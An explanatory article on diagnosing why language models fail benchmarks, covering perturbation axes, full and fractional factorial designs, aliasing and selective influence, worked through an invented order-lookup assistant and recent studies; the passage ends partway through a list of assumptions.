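# Diagnostic benchmarks: varying test conditions independently to find which capability failed

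## What does a single benchmark score hide?

A benchmark is a standard test that gives every AI model the same set of problems and has a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, one of its examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric counts an answer as correct if it exactly matches the expected one.

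Researchers usually report benchmark results as an aggregate score, the average of a model's results over all items. This score is useful for ranking models and tracking progress from year to year, but it shows only how often a model fails, not why. The designers of a diagnostic benchmark look for the reasons by changing one feature of the test at a time, or several in planned combinations, so that they can trace a drop in performance to a particular capability.

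A capability is an ability that a task calls on, such as retrieving a fact, calculating or following an instruction. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so testers infer it from behaviour, as a teacher infers a pupil's grasp of fractions from written answers. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes connecting an unseen ability with a concrete measurement as the central difficulty of test design.

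Most benchmarks make it difficult to trace a failure to one capability, because their items call on several at once. In 61.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the phenomenon being measured was defined in the benchmark's own paper as a composite. "Agentic capabilities", for instance, included both recognising what a user wants and producing output in a fixed structure. An item that requires both can score zero whichever one fails.

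Averaging loses more information. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) give the example of a model that answers 90% of microbiology questions correctly but only 50% of plant biology questions. If a test has equal numbers of both, the model's biology score is 70%, which doesn't match its accuracy in either subject. When most of the questions come from one subject, the score mostly reflects that subject. They found that biology dominates ARC-Easy, a widely used set of science questions.

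A lenient scoring rule can also hide failures. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, gave several models 615 questions from business-school cases and graded the answers against checklists. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers scored 88.4% when each satisfied point earned credit, and the same answers scored 49.6% when an answer had to satisfy every point on its checklist.

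### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how a score differs from a diagnosis. A shop's assistant, built on a language model, answers customers' questions about their orders. Each test item contains a customer's order record, a request and the correct answer. In one item, the record lists five orders and the customer asks, "What did order 1042 cost?" For that order, the record lists 40 dollars for the goods and 4 dollars for delivery, so the correct answer is 44 dollars.

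This is a base item, the unperturbed test item from which testers make altered versions. A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change to a test item or its environment. The shop's testers use three:

- **L, a longer record.** The record lists fifty orders where it used to list five. The extra orders have nothing to do with the question.
- **S, more calculation steps.** In place of the 40-dollar subtotal, the record lists three goods at 18, 12 and 15 dollars and a discount of 5 dollars. One addition has become four operations.
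- **W, a reworded request.** The customer writes, "Could you tell me how much I ended up paying for order 1042?"

The correct answer is 44 dollars in every version.

The test has three axes, or features that testers can change independently of one another (statisticians call them "factors"). These are record length (L), calculation steps and wording. Each setting of an axis is a level, so "five orders" and "fifty orders" are the two levels of L. A cell is one combination of levels across all axes. Three axes with two levels each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, and the base item belongs to the cell with the short record, the single addition and the plain request. The testers run every base item in all eight cells, so each cell has the same number of items and the aggregate score is the plain average of the eight cell scores.

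Two models take the test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all eight cells | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| L: short record / long record | 80% / 55% | 70% / 65% |
| S: one step / four steps | 70% / 65% | 80% / 55% |
| W: plain request / reworded request | 70% / 65% | 70% / 65% |

Each percentage below the top row averages four cells. The two models tie on a leaderboard, but their failure profiles, meaning their results reported axis by axis in the lower rows, are quite different. Model A loses 25 points when the record grows and 5 when the calculation grows. The losses are reversed for Model B.

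A developer who knew only that both models scored 67.5% would have no reason to treat them differently. Given the profiles, Model A's developer would change how orders reach the model, perhaps by adding a search step that fetches only order 1042. Model B's developer would give it a calculator or train it on longer sums. Swapping these remedies would waste most of the effort, since a calculator would do little to improve Model A's accuracy on long records. The profiles would also help a shop that cannot alter either model choose between them. If its customers rarely place more than five orders, Model A is the better choice, scoring 80% against Model B's 70%.

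Model A's worse performance on long records doesn't by itself show that it is bad at retrieving facts. Long records also contain more irrelevant prices, and the model could be adding some of them to the sum.

### Sorting, labelling and intervening

Evaluators have three main ways to break down a score. They can sort the existing questions into groups, read the failed answers and label what went wrong, or change the test on purpose.

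Sorting takes the least work, because it needs no new test runs. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated it. A language model briefly describes the capability that each question calls on, and a clustering program groups similar descriptions into a tree that runs from broad capabilities to narrow ones. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. Breakdowns like this can also guide training. In *EvalTree*, generated training data aimed at the weak spots raised accuracy on MATH two and a half times as much as data aimed at mathematical ability in general.

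Questions on different topics also differ in length, difficulty and format. Suppose the shop sorts its customers' real questions into "delivery" and "refunds", and the assistant does badly on refunds. Refund questions require subtraction and tend to be rambling, and they may come mostly from customers with long order histories. Any of these could cause the low score, and sorting by topic alone can't show which one did.

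Question length by itself seems to matter considerably. In *BnMMLU* (2025), a test of knowledge in Bengali, every model made more errors on longer questions. The error rate of the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranged from 19% to 31% across the length groups. A model could thus appear weak in a subject only because that subject's questions are long.

Other topic scores reflect the questions more than the model. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models to recall several facts at once and list them. Travel was the easiest topic and Lifestyle the hardest for every model they compared, so they attributed the pattern to the dataset. Someone who tested only one of those models could easily have reported a specific weakness in Lifestyle. Patel and colleagues likewise found that three models' scores put the business disciplines in nearly the same order. Discipline and question type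 together explained just 5.1% of the variation in scores between questions.

On Patel and colleagues' finance questions, the models averaged 85.9% for cases about real firms and 70.9% for cases about fictional ones. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the real firms' finances during training. If that is right, a single score for "finance" mixes skill in finance with memory of particular companies.

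Comparing two models on the same group of questions partly solves this problem, because both face the same lengths and formats. But the comparison doesn't show which feature of the questions accounts for the difference in scores. Statistical methods that infer abilities from existing scores also use unaltered questions, so they have the same limitation.

Labelling a failed attempt means reading its transcript, which is everything the model wrote, and naming the mistake. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this. For each failure, the labelling model receives the question, any reference answer and any correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the failed answer against the list and labels the first major error. The procedure produced 17 broad categories of error from about 7,000 failures by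 83 models on 35 datasets.

About 44% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA, three tests with a reputation for hard reasoning, had little to do with reasoning. They were more technical mistakes, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving out a required part of the answer. A benchmark's name is evidently a poor guide to which capability failed.

A label is still an interpretation after the fact. If the shop's assistant adds the delivery charge from a neighbouring order, one reader will call that a retrieval error and another a calculation error, and the transcript may not show which is right. A bare "52 dollars" gives a reader even less evidence, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues kept to tasks where models write out more than a final answer. They also checked their categories by asking a second model to choose between the assigned label and another drawn at random. It chose the assigned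 one 92% of the time, but this is a lenient test, since a random label will often be plainly wrong. Because the procedure covers only failures, it doesn't show how often the model completed the same step correctly.

Intervening means making the change and watching the result. The testers take the item about order 1042, replace the five-order record with the fifty-order one and run the assistant again. The request, the prices and the correct answer stay the same, and anything odd about this order is present in both versions, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Sorting doesn't allow this comparison because it compares different questions. With labelling, testers see what happened under one set of conditions and have to guess what would have happened under others. Only intervening lets them hold everything else fixed, to the extent that they can change one thing without disturbing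 another.

*ListQA* reports scores by topic, such as Travel and Lifestyle, but it also includes a more informative intervention. No model scored above 37% when answering from memory without extra reasoning time. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then gave models the Wikipedia page each question was based on, keeping the questions and formatting instructions the same. Scores rose steeply for every model compared. The models could evidently assemble a list once they had the facts, so most of the original failure was in recalling the facts, which the topic scores could not have shown.

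Interventions take more work and money than sorting and labelling. Somebody has to write the altered versions, check that the expected answers are still right, and pay for the extra runs. Testers also learn only about the conditions they thought to vary, though sorting and labelling are good ways to find candidates.

### Where the method came from

Much of the present method goes back to three projects of 2019 and 2020. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) drew on software testing to introduce CheckList, a grid with linguistic capabilities, such as negation, in its rows and types of test in its columns. Testers fill the grid with many small, targeted examples. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues objected that a single aggregate statistic made it hard to find out where a model was failing and how to fix it. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner,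 Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced contrast sets, groups of test items that experts make by slightly editing an existing item, usually so that the correct answer changes. They built contrast sets for ten language datasets, and performance fell by as much as 25% on some.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, including fog, blur and digital noise, to the same photographs at five levels of severity and reports results for each type. Error scores are scaled so that an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. The newer ResNet-50 averaged about 77, but its scores ranged from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur.

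Recent benchmarks for language models have a layout similar to ImageNet-C's. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) computes scores for each pairing of perturbation family and severity level. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which tests models that call outside software, matches its perturbations to the stages of a call and traces each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Apart from a little compression from the file format, each photograph in ImageNet-C has only one corruption, so the benchmark has no results for a picture that is both foggy and blurred.

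## How do planned combinations separate the effects of several changes?

ImageNet-C scores fog and blur separately, so its results don't show whether the accuracy lost to each would add up in a photograph with both, or whether the combined loss would be much larger than the sum. The shop's testers have the same problem when a customer with fifty past orders asks about an order whose total takes four steps to calculate.

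Statisticians first solved this problem for farm trials. In *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) trace experiments that vary several factors together back to at least the 1840s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. The term "factorial design" dates from 1935 and the work of Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates. It means a test plan that runs combinations of factor levels rather than only changing one factor at a time.

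Suppose the shop runs a third model, Model C, in all eight cells. Each cell's label lists the changes it contains.

| | Plain request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Short record, one step | none: 0.90 | W: 0.90 |
| Long record, one step | L: 0.60 | LW: 0.60 |
| Short record, four steps | S: 0.80 | SW: 0.80 |
| Long record, four steps | LS: 0.40 | LSW: 0.40 |

Model C averages 67.5%, so it would tie with Models A and B on a leaderboard. For now, we assume these success rates are exact, as if the testers had unlimited items.

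### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest plan is to run the base items as they are and then with each change on its own. This would fill only four cells: none, L, S and W. The long record lowers the success rate by 0.30 from the unperturbed 0.90, the extra steps lower it by 0.10, and the rewording does not change it.

These answers correctly describe what each change does to an otherwise easy item, but they can mislead testers who use them to predict results on harder items. If the two losses added up, Model C would succeed on 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.50 of the items with a long record and four steps, but it succeeds on only 0.40. None of the four cells contains both changes, so the testers could not have found the extra ten-point loss in their data. Walwyn and colleagues recount Fisher's complaint that a series of single-factor experiments gives "no light whatever" on how ingredients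 interact.

One-at-a-time testing also wastes runs. Suppose the shop can do 80 runs, each being one attempt at one item. One-at-a-time testing splits them over four cells, so the estimate for L compares 20 runs with 20 others and makes no use of the runs for S and W. Testing all eight cells leaves only 10 runs in each, but half of all the runs have a long record and half a short one, so the estimate for L compares 40 runs with 40. The same is true for S and W. If the runs are independent and equally noisy, using all eight cells halves the variance of each estimate.

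In its favour, one-at-a-time testing needs very few cells. With ten axes it takes 11, while running every combination of two levels takes 1,024.

### What all eight cells can show

A full factorial design runs every combination. The main effect of an axis is the average change in performance when that axis changes level, taken over the levels of the other axes. For Model C:

- With a long record, the four success rates are 0.60, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.40, which average 0.50. With a short record they are 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.80, which average 0.85. The main effect of L is 0.50 − 0.85 = −0.35.
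- With four steps the average is 0.60 and with one step it is 0.75, so the main effect of S is −0.15.
- The average is 0.675 with either wording, so the main effect of W is 0.

L and S both look worse here than when each was tested alone, because each average now includes cells where the other change is also present.

An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one axis depends on the level of another. With a one-step sum, lengthening the record moves success from 0.90 to 0.60, a change of −0.30. With a four-step sum it moves success from 0.80 to 0.40, a change of −0.40. The difference between these differences, −0.40 − (−0.30) = −0.10, measures the L-by-S interaction. Starting from S gives the same answer, since extra steps cost 0.10 on short records and 0.20 on long ones. (All of this is in percentage points, and two changes that interact on that scale may not do so on another.)

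Many statisticians follow Yates and report half the difference of differences, so the interaction here would be −0.05. Readers need to know which convention a study uses, because the full difference is twice as large. According to Walwyn and colleagues, Yates halved it because this makes main effects and interactions equally precise and lets readers recover the separate effects by adding or subtracting. The effect of L with a one-step sum is the main effect minus the halved interaction, −0.35 − (−0.05) = −0.30. With a four-step sum, it is the main effect plus the halved interaction, −0.35 + (−0.05) = −0.40.

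The main effect of −0.35 is the average of −0.30 and −0.40, so it matches neither. The test plan gives the two values equal weight. A shop whose customers almost never need a four-step total should expect an effect close to −0.30.

Whether this matters depends on what the experimenters want to know. ISIS-2, a trial that Walwyn and colleagues describe, randomised 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The researchers assumed that the drugs did not interact, which let them use every patient to estimate each drug's effect. Richard Peto had promised "two independent answers for the price of one" from such trials. If the drugs had interacted, each answer would have mixed a drug's effect when given alone with its effect when given alongside the other. Testers looking for the cause of a failure have less reason to assume that there is no interaction,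 because they hope to find cases where a model copes with each difficulty alone but not with both together.

Eight cells yield eight independent numbers: the overall average, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, which measures how much the L-by-S interaction changes with W. For Model C, the main effect of W and all interactions involving W are zero.

### Analysis of variance

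Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, divides the total variation in the results among the main effects and interactions, and sets each share against the variation due to chance. In the example, take each cell's distance from the overall average of 0.675, square it and add up the eight squares. The total is 0.295. For a two-level axis in a balanced design, the part belonging to an effect is the number of cells times the square of half the effect:

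- L: 8 × 0.175² = 0.245, or 83% of the total
- S: 8 × 0.075² = 0.045, or 15%
- L-by-S: 8 × 0.025² = 0.005, or 2%

Papers often report such a share as η² (eta squared). A related measure, partial η², divides the variation due to the effect by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so it excludes variation due to the other effects.

An interaction can look trivial when measured by its share of variance. L-by-S explains under 2% of the variation between Model C's cells, but it accounts for the whole gap between the predicted success of 0.50 on the hardest items and the actual 0.40, which would matter to a shop with many customers like those in the hardest items.

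Success rates also vary from run to run. To judge whether an effect is more than noise, ANOVA compares the variation attributed to the effect with the variation among runs under identical conditions, each divided by the number of independent quantities that contribute to it. The ratio is called F, and a large F is unlikely to arise from chance alone. This test requires repeated runs or another estimate of the noise. If a design has one result per cell and as many effects as cells, no data remain for estimating the noise.

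### Running half the cells

If eight cells are too many, the testers can run a planned subset, called a fractional factorial design. For example, they could run only LSW, L, S and W. Each axis is on in two of these cells and off in the other two, and for any two axes, each of the four on/off combinations appears once.

The estimates for L and S are the same as before. For L it is (0.40 + 0.60)/2 − (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = −0.35, and for S it is (0.40 + 0.80)/2 − (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = −0.15. But for W the testers get (0.40 + 0.90)/2 − (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = −0.05. They would report that Model C is slightly sensitive to rewording, and might spend money training it on paraphrases, even though rewording makes no difference in any cell.

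The mistake is easier to see when each axis has a column coded +1 where the change is present and −1 where it is absent. An effect is the average result where its column is +1, minus the average where it is −1. The column for an interaction is the row-by-row product of its axes' columns.

| Cell | L | S | W | L × S | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSW | + | + | + | + | 0.40 |
| L | + | − | − | − | 0.60 |
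| S | − | + | − | − | 0.80 |
| W | − | − | + | + | 0.90 |
| none | − | − | − | + | 0.90 |
| LS | + | + | − | + | 0.40 |
| LW | + | − | + | − | 0.60 |
| SW | − | + | + | − | 0.80 |

Over all eight rows, the W column and the L × S column agree four times and disagree four times, so the data can separate the two effects. In the top four rows, the half the testers ran, the columns are identical, so the estimate for W is the sum of the W effect and the L-by-S interaction, 0 + (−0.05) = −0.05. Two effects are aliased when the data from a reduced design cannot distinguish them. L is also aliased with S-by-W, and S with L-by-W. The estimates for L and S were correct only because both of those interactions happen to be zero.

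Aliasing can also hide an effect. If rewording had really improved success by 0.05, the two contributions would have cancelled. The testers would have concluded that wording didn't matter and missed the interaction.

In the bottom four rows, the W column is the opposite of the L × S column. Running that half gives W an estimated effect of 0 − (−0.05) = +0.05. The two halves' estimates average 0, the true effect of W, and half the difference between them is −0.05, the halved interaction. Statisticians call adding such a complementary set a fold-over. Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, uses the same two halves as an example and proves the general rule that a fraction estimates a signed sum of the effect of interest and its aliases.

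The four results can be read another way if the testers already know from elsewhere that wording has no effect, alone or in combination. They can then ignore W, so their four cells become all four combinations of L and S, and the −0.05 is a correct estimate of the halved L-by-S interaction. Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, describe this as a projection property, meaning that when only a few factors matter, a well-chosen fraction contains a full design for those few, whichever they turn out to be. The four numbers are the same under both readings, so the testers need knowledge from outside the experiment to choose between them.

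### Resolution

In the half that the testers ran, the product of the L, S and W columns is +1 in every row. Statisticians call this the defining relation and write it as I = LSW, where I is a column of ones. Multiplying both sides by a factor's column gives that factor's alias. For example, multiplying by W gives W = LS, because a column of plus and minus ones times itself is a column of ones.

A longer defining relation mixes each effect with more of the others. Lin and Stufken work through a design with seven factors in 16 runs. Seven factors have 128 effects, counting the overall average, but the experiment can estimate only 16 numbers, so each number combines eight effects. The estimate of factor A's main effect is the sum of that effect and seven interactions, two of which involve only two factors.

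A design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral, summarises how badly it mixes effects. For regular two-level fractions like these, the resolution is the number of letters in the shortest product in the defining relation. The three half fractions below show the most common resolutions.

| Resolution | Smallest effects that can be aliases of a main effect | Smallest effects that can be aliases of a two-way interaction | Example |
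|---|---|---|---|
| III | two-way interactions | main effects | 3 axes in 4 cells |
| IV | three-way interactions | other two-way interactions | 4 axes in 8 cells |
| V | four-way interactions | three-way interactions | 5 axes in 16 cells |

The shop's half fraction has resolution III, and its error was the kind the table lists for that resolution. People usually defend fractions by arguing that effects tend to shrink as they involve more factors, so an estimate of a main effect mixed only with a four-way interaction is probably close to correct. This generalisation comes from experience in other fields, and a model that fails only when several difficulties coincide would be an exception.

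Aliasing can also be partial. Lin and Stufken give a 12-run design for up to eleven two-level factors in which no main effect shares a column with a two-way interaction, but their columns can have a correlation of one third. An estimated main effect then contains a third of each such interaction. Each interaction distorts the estimate less than it would under full aliasing, but many more interactions contribute.

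### Three recent designs for AI systems

Recent AI research has mostly used these plans to vary the parts of a system rather than the test conditions. Researchers switch a component on or off, whereas the shop's testers would lengthen a record. Both uses rely on the same arithmetic and can go wrong in the same ways.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five published improvements to language models: mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks), an optimiser called Muon, a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with a recurrent memory, extra normalisation, and a gate on the output of attention. Testing every combination would have taken 32 configurations, but Sengupta ran 16, using a resolution V half fraction, and trained each twice, with different random seeds, on about 300 million tokens. The outcome was loss,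 a measure of error in predicting the next token, so a negative effect is an improvement.

Experts lowered the loss by 0.098 on average, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to a model with none of the other changes, the same as normalisation's average. Averaged over the 16 combinations, however, it raised the loss by 0.002, well within the noise. Someone who tested each change alone would therefore have recommended the gate even to people planning to use the other four changes. The design can't show which of those four removes the gate's benefit. Sengupta had also narrowed the model's other layers to compensate for the gate, so a gate added to full-width layers might do better.

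Muon and the hybrid had the largest interaction, +0.012 by the halved convention. If the three-way interaction of the gate, normalisation and experts is negligible, Muon lowers the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and by 0.038 with it. The second round of training did not test this assumption, because repeating the same 16 combinations gives the same mixture of effects with less noise. Sengupta says that replication cannot separate them.

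The repeated runs were still useful. With one seed, there were 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate, which left no data for measuring noise. Sengupta first used a standard workaround that infers the noise from the spread of the estimated effects, assuming that most of them are zero. Many weren't, and the method's noise estimate was almost six times too high. Only experts, Muon and the hybrid stood out against that estimate, but normalisation and several interactions also stood out against the actual variation between repeated runs.

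In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four aids for a coding agent that wrote input files for scientific simulators: a search tool for the documentation, a validator the agent could call, a stop check that kept the agent from finishing until its files passed validation, and a crib sheet of simulator vocabulary, which they called memory. They decided against testing the aids one at a time because two aids might help only in combination. Instead, they ran eight of the 16 possible combinations in a resolution IV design.

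On 17 tasks for GEOS, a simulator of underground processes, document search lowered the score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other main effects were within about 0.011 of zero. Two-way interactions do not distort these estimates, but the interactions are aliased in pairs, meaning that the two in each pair share a single estimate. The published cell averages give the same contrast, about −0.010, for search combined with the stop check and for the validator combined with memory. Further analysis of those eight cells could not determine which of the two interactions is responsible.

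The same design gave a much clearer result on OpenFOAM, a simulator of fluid flow. The stop check raised the average score by 0.168, and no other aid changed it by more than 0.007. All four cells with the stop check scored higher than all four without it. Although each task ran only once per cell, an interaction would have to be very large to produce this pattern.

Ho and colleagues dropped the balanced plan on a third simulator, LAMMPS, and ran six combinations for each of two models. They report that memory had the largest effect with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, +2.13 on a ten-point scale. But the only combination without memory had no aids at all, and it scored 4.56. The other five each included memory and at least one more aid, and they averaged 6.69. The +2.13 is therefore the average gain of these five combinations over no aids, and the data give no reason to credit it to memory in particular.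 The evidence for document search is better, because two pairs of combinations differ only in whether the agent had it, and they show gains of 0.56 and 1.78.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Their eight axes were stages of the process, such as splitting documents or re-ranking search results, and each had two to five options. That makes 30,720 combinations. The half fractions above don't fit axes with unequal numbers of options, so the researchers used a computer search to pick 242 combinations that would let them estimate all the main effects and two-way interactions as precisely as possible. This is called a D-optimal design.

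The researchers reported an aliasing check on this plan, which few AI studies do. No two-way interaction had a correlation above 0.30 with any of the three-way interactions they examined. They acknowledge that 242 runs were too few to meet the stricter limits common in screening experiments, between 0.10 and 0.20.

Levy and colleagues planned 242 runs but dropped 63 that used one expensive option, after a separate test found no benefit from it, and another 12 failed. The remaining 167 runs were too few to estimate the full model's 232 quantities, which the original 242 could only just have supported. Even fewer combinations had usable scores for answer faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved documents support the answer. The team could no longer use one score per configuration to run the test it had announced in advance, which covered all 28 two-way interactions at once.

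They resorted to testing pairs of stages separately. For faithfulness, the largest interaction was between query rewriting and a checking step before the answer, with a partial η² of about 0.20. They then tested all 20 combinations of those two stages, holding everything else fixed. The interaction was still detectable (p = 0.007), but its partial η² was only 0.033. An interaction chosen because it was the largest of 28 in an incomplete design is likely to be smaller when retested.

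In their retrieval tests, the gains from three improvements, measured one at a time, predicted a combined gain of 47% in the quality of search results, but a pipeline containing all three gained 17%. This is a strong reason not to add up separate gains, but it doesn't cleanly measure how the three interact, because the combined pipeline also differed from the baseline in other ways, including how it compressed the retrieved text.

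### When a fraction is safe

With only three two-level axes, there is seldom a good reason to run only a fraction of the combinations. Once the shop's testers have a script for each change, the combined versions take little work to produce, although somebody should still check that they make sense. The saving in runs may also be smaller than it looks. Chen compared full and fractional designs with the same total number of units, each assigned at random to one cell. Halving the number of cells doubles the units in each, but each cell then counts for twice as much in the estimate, and on average the estimated precision is no better. A fraction is worthwhile when each cell takes a lot of work to set up, such as when every cell requires training another model.

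As the axes multiply, running every combination becomes impossible, and testing only a fraction of them becomes an attractive way to screen for the few axes worth a closer look. The ENACT trial, another of Walwyn and colleagues' examples, tested six changes to the feedback that hospital staff receive from clinical audits. Its researchers ran 32 of the 64 combinations with 638 participants, using a design in which main effects and two-way interactions were aliased only with higher-order interactions. The aim was to choose candidates for later trials, and a wrong choice at that stage is tolerable because it wastes only a follow-up study.

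A fraction is much riskier when the effect in question is small and one of its aliases is plausible, as with the shop's −0.05 for rewording. Long records and long calculations could easily make each other worse, so the testers should have suspected the L-by-S interaction before they blamed the wording. The −0.35 for record length is more reliable, because the interaction of steps and wording would have to be enormous to produce it. Testers can often reduce the risk by listing the interactions they consider likely and choosing a fraction in which none of those is an alias of an effect they care about.

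Testers who don't know which interactions to expect can draw the combinations at random. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) proves that including each change with probability one half, independently for every unit, is close to optimal for estimating interactions up to any chosen order. For the shop, this means tossing three coins for each run. No two effects are then permanently aliased, though some will be correlated by chance in a small sample. The paper's guarantee for interactions among up to k of p changes requires a number of observations proportional to kp³ᵏ ln p, which rises steeply with k.

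Some combinations can't be run. Ten simultaneous changes might turn a customer's request into gibberish, and a standard fractional design may well include that combination. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) presents designs in which every run contains the same limited number of changes, spread as evenly as possible. With seven changes taken three at a time, for example, seven runs are enough for each change to appear three times and each pair once. The paper applies these designs to the components of a prompt, where including every instruction can itself harm performance. However, fixing the number of changes per run makes the columns depend on one another, so the effects can't be separated as cleanly as in a full factorial.

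The most reliable protection is to plan from the start to run the other half of the combinations as well. Chen shows that a half fraction followed by its complement is as good as the full design, provided that the experimenters planned both stages in advance, assigned units to the stages at random, and nothing relevant changed in between. A vendor's update to the model between stages would break the last condition. Chen also warns that if testers check for interactions first and drop them from the analysis when the check finds none, the confidence intervals can contain the true effect less often than they should, because the check can easily miss an interaction large enough to matter.

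## When does a drop on one axis point to one capability?

The shop's testers know from the eight cells that longer records lower Model C's success, but they don't know whether the model has trouble finding the order, working out its total, or both. Varying record length and calculation steps separately doesn't guarantee that the two changes affect separate capabilities.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that a longer input can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can still find the facts it needs. They took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, and inserted irrelevant essays between the facts and the question. In separate runs on the same problems, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly. At 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open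 model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as it could without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The only remaining difference was the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's success at adding three numbers from a list of fifty still fell by 50 percentage points, from 97%.

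Three larger commercial models mostly lost less. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task and 7 to 8.5 points on grade-school word problems. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may lose less. Still, labeling the length axis "retrieval" would have led to a misdiagnosis of Llama.

### Selective influence

Psychologists had this problem long before AI researchers, because they also have to infer hidden processes from behaviour. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, proposed a criterion called separate modifiability. Two processes count as separate parts of a larger one if each can be changed without changing the other. The evidence for this is selective influence, where one axis affects process A but not B, and another affects B but not A.

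The cleanest way to look for selective influence is with pure measures, each of which reflects only one process. The shop's testers could measure finding by asking the assistant to copy out the entries for order 1042, and calculating by handing it the correct entries and asking for the total. If record length and calculation steps are selective, the results should follow this pattern:

| | Measure of finding | Measure of calculating |
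|---|---|---|
| Longer record (L) | changes | stays the same |
| More steps (S) | stays the same | changes |

Sternberg explains why the testers need all four results. If they only lengthen the record, and copying gets worse while calculating doesn't, the calculation test may be so easy that nothing would affect it. They can rule this out by showing that extra steps lower the calculation score. They also need to show that extra steps don't affect copying, because otherwise they have no evidence that calculating can change without finding changing too.

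One of Sternberg's examples is an experiment by Seth Roberts on how rats judge time. The rats pressed a lever for food, which became available a fixed time after a signal. On trials without food, their pressing sped up and then slowed down, peaking near the time when food usually came. Making food available 40 seconds after the signal instead of 20 delayed the peak by 20 seconds but had almost no effect on the peak rate (−1.3 presses a minute, standard error 2.5). Giving food on 80% of trials instead of 20% raised the peak rate by 42 presses a minute but moved the peak by only about a second. Roberts concluded that the rats' timing was separate from whatever set their rate of pressing.

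The "stays the same" results are the hardest to establish, because a small or noisy test will often miss a real change. Sternberg (2011), in *Modular processes in mind and brain*, calls it a common error to treat a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. Testers should decide beforehand how large a change they would ignore, then check that their data are precise enough to rule out anything larger. In the 2001 paper, Sternberg suggests accepting selectivity only if the unwanted effects average no more than, say, 10% of the intended ones.

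The model must also use the same method before and after the change. If the assistant opens a calculator for four-step totals but does one-step totals unaided, the testers are comparing two different methods. Sternberg recommends using more than two levels of each axis, partly to catch this. A steady decline in performance from five orders to twenty to fifty would fit a single method that gets harder with more orders, whereas a sudden drop at fifty could mean that the model has switched methods.

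### When one score reflects both steps

Most benchmarks record only whether the final answer is right. This is a composite measure, because finding and calculating both contribute to it. To test for selective influence with such a measure, testers need a combination rule, an assumption about how the processes' contributions combine.

For reaction times, the natural rule is addition. If a person completes one step before starting the next, the total time is the sum of the times for each step. Sternberg describes an experiment in which people responded to a digit by pressing keys. Blurring the digit added about 35 milliseconds, and requiring three keystrokes instead of one added about 25. The two delays were almost perfectly additive, with an interaction of 2 milliseconds and a standard error of 5, as expected if blurring slowed only the recognition of the digit and the extra keystrokes slowed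 only the response.

Success rates need a different rule. Let *a* be the probability that the assistant finds the right entries, and *b* the probability that it calculates correctly once it has them. If the answer is right only when both steps succeed, then

P(correct) = *a* × *b*.

Suppose the longer record changes *a* to *a′* and leaves *b* alone, while the extra steps change *b* to *b′* and leave *a* alone. The four cells with the plain request are then:

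- none: *a* × *b* = 0.90
- L: *a′* × *b* = 0.60
- S: *a* × *b′* = 0.80
- LS: *a′* × *b′* = (0.60 × 0.80) / 0.90 = 0.533

The long record preserves two thirds of the successes on one-step items, so it should preserve two thirds on four-step items too. The effects of selective changes multiply, so they add only on a logarithmic scale, where log P = log *a* + log *b*.

Schweickert, Fortin and colleagues (2014), in *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing*, used the same rule to analyse errors in a memory task. It depends on several assumptions:

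- Both steps are necessary. The assistant can't guess the total or read it off the record.
- The long record affects only finding, and the extra steps affect only calculating.
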